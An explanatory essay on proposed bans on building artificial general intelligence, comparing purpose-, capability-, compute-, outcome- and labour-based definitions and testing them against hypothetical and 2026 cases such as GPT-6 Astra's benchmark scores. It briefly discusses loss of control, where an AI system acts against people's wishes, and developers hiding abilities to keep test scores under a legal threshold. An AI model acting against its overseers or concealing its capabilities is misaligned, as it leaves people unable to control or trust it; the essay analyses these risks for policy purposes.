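# Banning the Attempt to Build Artificial General Intelligence, and How the Definition of AGI Decides Whether a Ban Can Work

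## What a ban on building AGI would forbid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Several companies are trying to build it. In 2025 and 2026 campaigners, researchers and legislators proposed laws and treaties to stop them. Each proposal has to define what it forbids, but no definition of AGI is generally agreed. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and lists several rival definitions.

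Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Many researchers expect AGI to come first and to speed up the arrival of ASI, since a machine that can do what people do can also do AI research. Some legislators use the word "superintelligence" for what most people would call AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office of an American bill of September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

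Developers want AGI because expert labour is scarce and expensive. A system that could do an expert's thinking would add to the work going into medicine, energy and education, and METR lists software, law, finance and engineering among the fields it could automate. A ban on AGI would clearly face a much richer industry than governments faced when they banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and the stock market value of the chip maker Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. The ratio between these figures means little, since one is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company.

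The main reason people give for a ban is loss of control. Automated training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine an AI system's behaviour, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that developers will not solve this problem before they reach superintelligence, and think human extinction a plausible result. They also fear that if developers do solve it, perhaps one to ten people would control the superintelligence. Others fear job losses. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs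 within one to five years. Opponents answer that a ban would forgo the benefits of AGI and that rivals would keep building it after one country stopped. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they propose a treaty.

### Bans, pauses, licences and limits on use

A ban is a legal prohibition on building a kind of system, with or without a condition for lifting it. A pause is a temporary halt that lasts until a set date or until safety rules are in place. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a well-known example of each. A 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific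 consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support.

A pause and a ban can be hard to tell apart in practice. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress never passed such legislation, the pause would be permanent, whereas a ban that lifts once a condition is met might end within a few years.

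A licence leaves the work legal for anyone who gets permission first. A limit on use allows people to build a system but forbids certain uses of it. The European Union's AI Act contains such limits, which it calls prohibitions. Article 5 forbids companies to market, put into service or use AI for practices such as social scoring, but a company may still build such a system in-house, as the lawyer Hernandez (2025) points out in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. One statute can also combine several of these tools. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced systems and require federal approval before anyone deploys them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

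Drafters of a ban must also choose whether to forbid developing AGI or only deploying it, which means putting it to work for users. For most products, a rule on deployment comes soon enough, since a car, for example, doesn't endanger the public until it leaves the factory. Supporters of an AGI ban think AI is different, which is a reason to forbid development. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as its making.

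Strictly speaking, AGI has been developed only once it exists, so a law against only the completed act would let a developer work towards AGI for years and would make the work illegal only on the day it succeeded. This explains the interest in banning the attempt. According to its summary, the American bill penalizes anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions. To prove that a laboratory attempted to build AGI, however, a prosecutor must first be able to tell the court what AGI is.

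### Four tasks for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions, drawn from European Union and United States law. A definition should be precise, understandable, practicable, and flexible enough to still apply as technology advances. It should not cover harmless things (over-inclusion) or miss dangerous ones (under-inclusion). For a ban on building AGI, these requirements amount to four tasks.

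Developers must be able to tell in advance from the definition what they may not do. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", in the words of a 1926 Supreme Court decision that Schuett cites, and vagueness is a reasonable concern when the penalty is prison. Schuett doubts that a definition of AGI can meet this standard, because AGI is distinguished by the generality of its intelligence, and he expects any definition of that generality to be highly vague.

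A common reply is that the law is full of vague words and courts cope. Hernandez answers that society can recover from a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but could not recover from a mistake about a system able to end civilisation. That makes mistakes more serious, but a precise rule would not necessarily produce fewer of them, because it can draw an exact line in the wrong place. Schuett's own, more modest answer is that vagueness comes in degrees, and that a legislature that leaves the word undefined only passes the problem to judges.

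Inspectors need something they can test before any harm occurs. Arms control offers a model because much of it is based on quantities. Hernandez cites 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. An inspector can check these figures without judging how likely nuclear war is, but AI has no equally obvious quantity to measure.

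A good definition also excludes AI that people want. Schuett gives the example of a rule on machines that physically manipulate their surroundings, which would cover both industrial robots and vending machines. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the American bill on similar grounds, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

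Finally, the definition has to be hard to evade. Hernandez compares AI companies to multinationals that obey the letter of tax law and still avoid most of the tax. Technical vocabulary gives AI companies room to do the same. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed how regulators and scholars use the terms "model" and "system" and found the line between them unclear. They propose that a model consists of the trained numbers and their arrangement, while a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, including the interface through which people use it. They describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, told regulators that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from its database. They add that privacy law did more than this argument to decide where the company could operate. If a ban applied only to models, a developer could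 make a similar move by keeping the model just below the legal line and supplying the missing ability through the software around it.

These tasks conflict. An exact number gives fair warning and is easy to check, but its precision also lets a company's lawyers see how far the company can go without breaking the ban.

### Five ways to define the target

The definitions in the debate fall into five kinds. The table gives an invented sample rule for each. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training measures how much computation went into a model.

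| Kind of definition | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose-based | No one may do AI research or training with the aim of building AGI. |
| Capability-based | No one may develop an AI system that performs at professional level on 90 of the 100 tests on an official list. |
| Input-based | No one may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train an AI system. |
| Outcome-based | No one may develop an AI system that could cause human extinction. |
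| Labour-based | No one may develop an AI system that could do most paid work in place of people. |

Real proposals are more elaborate than this. Because generality is hard to define, Schuett suggests that legislators instead name precursor capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from Scher and colleagues, who would also require a licence and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports on a British bill that defines the systems it covers by outcome, as those that can seriously damage national security because they can displace or subvert the human authorities. METR's briefing uses a working definition based on labour, under which AGI is AI that automates the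 vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

Suppose a company called Lantern sells a popular chatbot and is about to train its next model. Its charter commits it to building AGI. The training will use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model. Lantern's engineers expect the new model to perform at a professional level on 60 of the 100 official tests and think it could do about a fifth of paid work, mostly customer service and routine programming. Would the ban forbid this training run?

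Under the purpose-based rule, Lantern may not build the new model, because its charter says it aims to build AGI. The ban applies before anyone switches on a chip, even if the new model is certain to be worse than the old one. If Lantern rewrites the charter to promise the world's best office assistant instead, the same project, with the same engineers, chips and model, is legal unless investigators can prove from emails or testimony that the aim has not changed.

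The capability-based rule allows Lantern to proceed because its forecast of 60 is well below 90. But Scher and colleagues warn that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It would help if inspectors tested unfinished versions during training. If the result is still 93, however, Lantern will have broken the law by accident, and the forbidden system will already be on its computers.

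Under the input-based rule Lantern must stop, because it plans to use four times the permitted computing power. Inspectors can check this from the number of chips and the hours they run, without waiting to see what the model can do. But because the rule doesn't measure ability, a model that is banned now could later be trained within the limit. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, Lantern could train an equally able model with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and with about 4.4 × 10²³ after two, which is under the limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for this reason. The outcome also depends on where the limit is set. The American bill would start its pause at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and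 superintelligence ban*, and Lantern's planned model is already below that.

The outcome-based rule gives no usable answer. The sample rule forbids systems that *could* cause extinction, and a regulator might in principle judge that beforehand, so Hernandez's argument that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done seems too strong. But no accepted test exists for making that judgment, and Lantern and the regulator would each find distinguished experts to support them. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Most did not, and the question was about a far stronger system than a chatbot.

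The labour-based rule allows the model because it can do only a fifth of paid work, and the rule bans systems that can do most of it. Someone would still have to decide how to measure that share. Counting lost jobs would not work because, as METR notes, the effect on employment depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and on legal barriers to automation. The count would also come too late. The rule also permits some dangerous systems. A system that was useless in an office but brilliant at AI research could do only a small fraction of the world's paid work, so Lantern could legally build it and use it to design a system that the rule bans.

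## 1997 to 2026: competing definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland gave an early definition of AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a 1997 conference. He asked how new technology might upset the balance between armed states. Most of the paper concerns machines that could copy themselves molecule by molecule, but Gubrud thought that advanced AI could create much the same dangers by itself. By AGI he meant a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The system need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

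The third condition comes from his argument. During the Cold War, Gubrud wrote, people limited the pace of weapons development more than materials or technology did. Workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and soldiers may resist a senseless war. A machine that could replace human brains in running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle would remove those limits. A government could then order a fully automated arms industry into action at once, and two rivals with such industries would each fear that the other would start first. Gubrud didn't propose a ban on AGI. Apart from further nuclear disarmament, he thought the most important step at the time was a treaty against weapons in orbit.

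He was describing a danger rather than drafting a law, so he named no test and no one to carry it out. His first condition would give a court little help, because electronic components, by his own account, already passed signals a million times faster than neurons, and there is no agreed way to compare the complexity of a computer with that of a brain. The third condition is more promising, because witnesses can testify about whether a machine runs a mine. But a defendant would point to some phase of industry that the machine couldn't handle, and the prosecutor would reply that "essentially any" doesn't mean "every". The evidence would also come late, because the surest way to prove that a system is usable in war is to show that it has already been used in one.

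According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientists took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s for a different reason. They thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as an insult to everyone whose goals were more limited. As robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A ban using this later meaning could cover a system that would fail Gubrud's test.

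OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a test of labour replacement that leaves open how to measure the work. This is stricter than the common definition in one respect, because it requires systems to outperform people rather than match them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has since said that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the year it arrived. A company can operate without an agreed date, but a criminal law can't easily do so, because the same work would be legal before that date and a crime after it.

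### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. One was to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. They then rated systems on two scales, depth of performance and breadth of tasks. Programs that aren't AI fall below the first level.

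| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people |

A system at any of these levels is either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as an example of a virtuoso but narrow system. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 counted as "Emerging AGI". A statute that banned "AGI" using the definition from Morris and colleagues, without naming a level, would therefore outlaw chatbots that millions of people already used. Aguilera Briones, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026),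 points out that the second level, "Competent AGI", is the one that fits what most people have meant by AGI.

To use percentiles, a court would need a list of tasks and a group of people to compare the machine with. Morris and colleagues supplied neither, and did not say how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the right tasks remained an active area of research.

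The choice of tasks can decide whether a system is legal. Suppose a law bans any system that reaches the competent level on most tasks, and a regulator draws up a list of 20. A model beats the median skilled adult on 12 of them, so it is illegal. A second regulator thinks the list leans too heavily on clerical work and replaces five clerical tasks that the model passed with five long projects that it fails. The same model now passes 7 of 20 and is legal. The comparison group matters as well. A machine translator might beat the median bilingual person but lose to the median professional translator, and both groups could be called skilled.

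Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify such systems, sets out their alternative, which has five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. At one level, a system can operate across most human cognitive domains. More levels would let a legislature choose more precisely where to draw the line, but someone would still have to count the domains a system covers. Google's own researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to govern well and proposes a taxonomy of the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

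### A score out of 100

By then, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist well known for his doubts about it. They score ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI. They graded two OpenAI models on this scale.

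| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories (fluency and accuracy) | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

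Each ability consists of narrower ones, each with its own points. Long-term storage, for example, includes recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and speed includes drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds. The zeros for storage matter because a system that can't keep what it learns has to start over in every conversation. Both models' four retrieval points were all for fluency. They earned none for accuracy because they often made up facts.

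Hendrycks and colleagues chose to specify tasks that anyone can check by hand with the best methods available at the time, instead of publishing a fixed, automatic test. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers. They accept that graders may arrive at different totals, and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. That is sensible for research, but in a trial the prosecution and the defence would each bring their own grader. A statute could fix this by naming an official grader and an appeals procedure. A court could then apply this definition more readily than the Levels of AGI, because the abilities and sample questions are already written down.

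If a law banned only systems that score 100, the weights would make no difference, because such a system has full marks in every ability. But that law would forbid only the finished AGI. Legislators who wanted a margin of safety would choose a lower score, say 70, and the weights could then decide whether a system is legal. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57 and would be legal. If the first four abilities in the table counted for 20 points each and the other six shared the remaining 20, the same results would give GPT-5 about 79, and it would be illegal. If long-term storage counted for 28 points and each of the others for 8, GPT-5 would score about 46. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting all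 ten results along with the total.

That last example creates a problem for a ban, because a developer who deliberately left long-term storage out of a system could keep its score from ever exceeding 90, whatever else the system could do. The developer could then make up for the gap with a very large working memory or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. They are right if the aim is to understand how a mind is built, but an inspector worried about harm has less reason to care whether the system has stored a fact or looks it up.

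A ban that made high-scoring models illegal would also give developers a reason to want low scores. Today companies want high scores, and the paper advises graders to rephrase questions in case a model has practised on them. Rephrasing the questions wouldn't reveal abilities that a developer had hidden.

Finally, some of the systems that supporters of a ban fear most might never count as AGI under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that could engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic, attack power grids and financial systems, or carry out all AI research without people. A system could do any of these things and still lose points for musical judgment. The paper also distinguishes AGI from "Replacement AI", which would make human labour economically obsolete. The standard for AGI is stricter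 than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, since a full score requires mastery of every ability tested and not just a college degree.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

A definition of AGI has had legal force in at least one contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main shareholders. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until OpenAI reached AGI. According to 2024 press reports that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the two companies had considered AGI to be a system that can generate $100 billion in profit.

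A court would find this definition easier to apply than any of the earlier ones, because auditors routinely measure profit and judges are used to disputes about accounts. Lawyers might still dispute the word "can", since a system may be able to earn money that it hasn't yet earned. But profit has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent, and a dangerous system that never left the laboratory might earn nothing. That may not have mattered much to two companies dividing up income, but it would matter for a ban.

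On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the two companies had changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel ruled or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

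The same deal lifted a contractual ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI without OpenAI, TechRepublic reports. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, it had to stay under a limit on computing power. The contract thus went from forbidding Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own to limiting the computing power it could use. A computing limit has the practical advantage that it applies before anyone has to decide whether a system qualifies as AGI.

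The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed (quoted in Simon Willison's blog history of the clause). By the end of April they had removed the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but the new terms make those payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

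In effect, two dates and a cap replaced the definition. The companies said they wanted clarity and predictability, but they were also renegotiating other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't show that the definition was unworkable. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers chose to do without their private definition and the panel meant to apply it. A legislature that wants a pause can likewise use a date instead of a definition, but it would still have to define what a ban prohibits.

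### Whether law should use the term at all

Some researchers would go further and drop AGI as a goal. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, a position paper by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes six "traps". The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. The others are bad science built on undefined targets, treating choices about values as purely technical, letting hype or luck determine the goals, using a tool's generality as a reason to postpone hard decisions, and excluding the people those decisions affect. The paper mainly recommends being highly specific about what a project is for.

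They wrote for researchers and took no position in the paper on a ban, but the first trap applies to campaigns as well as laboratories. One person who signs a petition to ban AGI may be picturing a machine that escapes control, and another a machine that takes over office work. Both can sign only because the petition doesn't specify which machine it would ban. When a legislator tries to turn it into a bill, the two may find they want different laws.

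Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the position paper, told Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that powerful people use the term as a story to advance technology that suits them. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, and that different abilities can work against each other, as when young children learn quickly but plan badly. If she is right, a law against AGI would have nothing to ban unless it used one of the more practical definitions. A court could decide whether a system does 90 listed tasks as well as a professional without believing that a single quality called general intelligence lies behind them.

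The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). In their view, no level of ability brings sudden effects on society, because the effects depend on how people adopt a technology, which takes a long time. An announcement that somebody had built AGI would therefore not call for any particular action from policymakers. This is a strong argument against treating AGI as an economic event, but supporters of a ban reject its premise for loss of control. Scher and colleagues fear a system that acts against people's wishes, which could have sudden effects even if firms had not bought it. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is a useful legal category is about whether such effects depend on adoption, which better definitions won't settle.

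People usually defend vague words in law by saying that courts cope with them, and this defence also covers contested terms such as "reasonable care". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree, writing that contested ideas are a problem only when people ignore the disagreement. Aguilera Briones makes a related point using the work of the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described concepts that competent people keep disputing because they use the words to praise or condemn as well as to describe. On this view, more evidence about AI won't settle what AGI means. But a government can decide who has the authority to adopt a definition, certify that a system meets it and revise it, and whether those people can profit from the answer.

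That seems right as far as it goes. A regulation needs to fit only one definition of AGI, even if no regulation could fit them all, as Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American. But the comparison with "reasonable care" is weaker than it looks. Judges give that phrase its meaning through thousands of ordinary cases, about wet floors and careless drivers, so a lawyer can tell a client roughly what it requires. A ban on AGI might produce a handful of cases in a decade, each about a system unlike the last one. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, observes that legal frameworks need fixed definitions to establish rights and duties, and that the words "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" each depend on the others for their meaning. She concludes that governments should adopt flexible rules and revise them often. That approach suits a regulator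 who issues licences but fits badly with a criminal prohibition, which has to give fair warning of what it forbids.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

These problems became real on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. On the same day the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, published two very different scores for it. The tests grew out of the work of François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs tasks it has practised. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve.

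The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing information to the model and carrying out its moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation treats it as the fair basis for comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model "saturates" the test. The foundation said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

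A law banning any AI that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have allowed Astra on one harness and prohibited it on the other. The result would depend on whether the law applied to the model or the system, a distinction Sun and colleagues draw, because the two tests used the same trained weights with different software around them. A regulator who cares about danger should probably use the higher score, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model would give it the best harness available. But then a model's legal status could change after its release. If Astra had scored 62.7% on every existing harness and someone outside OpenAI had then published one that raised its score above 90%, the model would have become illegal without any action by OpenAI.

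Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The definition he had signed the year before, with Hendrycks and colleagues, helps explain how someone can accept Astra's near-perfect test score and still deny that it is AGI. Their definition places the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests under reasoning about new problems, which is worth ten points out of 100, so even a perfect score on the puzzles would earn at most ten.

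The next table applies each definition to Astra on the day of its release, as if a ban had rested on that definition alone.

| Definition in the ban | What the court would need | Likely result on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's definition (1997) | Proof that the system is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation | Legal unless a prosecutor could gather such proof |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A measure of most economically valuable work | No clear answer, because no official measure exists |
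| Levels of AGI, general and at level 1 | Performance equal to an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks | Illegal, along with chatbots released years earlier |
| Levels of AGI, general and at level 2 | A list of tasks and a sample of skilled adults | No clear answer until a regulator chose both |
| *A Definition of AGI*, score of 100 | Full marks on all ten abilities | Legal if any ability fell short, whatever its ARC-AGI-3 score |
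| Reported profit figure | Proof that it can generate $100 billion in profit | Legal if the court counted only money already earned |

Aguilera Briones had found a similar spread with older systems. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he applied five families of definitions to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels, psychological tests or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence about labour. He did all the scoring himself and says others still need to repeat it, so the exact pattern may not hold. But it is hard to doubt that the answer depends on the definition, because the definitions measure different things.

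A court also could not have applied these definitions in time. A ban on development has to stop the work before the model exists, and each test in the table needs a model to examine. Earlier models' scores would have given inspectors little warning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. An inspector who used that score to judge whether OpenAI's next model might pass a 90% threshold would have had no obvious reason to stop the training.

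## Up to 2024: from early doubts to the idea of banning the attempt

Early critics of a ban doubted that an inspector could recognise a step towards AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI research at any stage. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public that useful human-level AI is close. Until then, a government would have to forbid work that looked harmless and already made money. Afterwards, the benefits would look so large that some countries would press ahead while others were still negotiating.

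The main difficulty they saw with an early ban was separating AGI from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. They asked at what level of intelligence a law would forbid a search engine that understands questions, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They also asked who would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing approved statistics with better machine-learning code if a government banned AI trading systems. They believed that narrow AI and "proto-AGI" differ in kind, but they couldn't turn the difference into a rigorous test and concluded that no rule was clear enough to write into policy.

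As evidence, they cited a workshop where a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise such tests and reached no definitive conclusions. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the participants' own, milder account of the meeting, held at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The participants wanted a shared roadmap for researchers, not a law. Because human intelligence varies so much, they judged it "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI. They settled for seven test scenarios and a broad goal, borrowed from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, of automating most tasks that people do for pay. In one scenario, a robot knocks at the door of an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes the householder a cup of coffee.

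In 2009, a robot that passed the coffee test would have impressed anyone, but a failure would have revealed little about how close its makers were to AGI. To ban steps towards AGI, lawmakers need to know the order of those steps, which Adams and colleagues deliberately declined to give. Some robotics researchers expected to start with perception and movement, while logic researchers preferred to start with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one group. An inspector using the roboticists' order might have approved the logicians' most advanced system.

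Goertzel helped write the workshop report and was building his own AGI system, OpenCog, so he had a stake in the answer. His project also weakens the objection. Goertzel and Pitt point out that parts of OpenCog worked well as narrow AI, and an inspector who examined only those parts would have found nothing unusual. But they also describe OpenCog as explicitly focused on AGI. Its developers knew what they were trying to build, even if no test of the software could show it, and a law can include intent as a criterion.

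Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, came close to that idea. They proposed a treaty and a global watchdog with the authority to intercept "unlawful attempts at AGI development" and to freeze or end them, but they did not define an attempt. They preferred to have AGI built by a single international project modelled on the International Space Station, so the treaty would have outlawed only AGI work that broke its rules.

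### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), avoided the problem of definition. It called for a six-month halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the early signatures on 29 March, and the total later passed 31,000.

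The body of the letter mentions AGI only in a reference to a statement by OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute never said outright why it left the term undefined, but its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggest a reason. The institute told readers who thought AGI was hype that this was fine, and that AI systems were growing more powerful "regardless how we name it". It also accepted that not all signatories agreed with everything in the letter. By comparing future systems with an existing product, the institute could gather people who disagreed about what AGI was and whether it was possible.

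The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise. When asked what it meant, the Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers considered the total computation used in training a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which it did not specify. Elsewhere in the same answers, it described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4. That is a different standard, because a developer with better methods can train a smaller model that outperforms a larger one. OpenAI also had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

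This vagueness did little harm to a voluntary six-month pause, because the Future of Life Institute was addressing a handful of companies that all knew whether their next model was meant to beat GPT-4. A permanent law would need to be more precise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, supports thresholds because they spare small companies and academics. But it recommends them only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since computation is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be.

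The laboratories didn't pause. In November 2023, Aguirre went further than the letter in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), arguing that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. He proposed starting with hard national and international limits, verified by security features in the hardware. The proposal aimed to stop AGI by controlling what developers use, and it left open whether a law could forbid the project itself.

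### TsviBT's question

On 13 March 2024 a writer on AI risk who uses the name TsviBT put that question to two online forums. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) asked readers to suppose that a ban already had political support, and to say what the law should forbid. He ruled out answers that would only slow AI down in general, such as limits on chip exports or inspections of data centres. He wanted a ban on research "aimed at creating artifacts that are more capable in general than humanity". He called this target AGI, though it is closer to superintelligence than to what AGI usually means.

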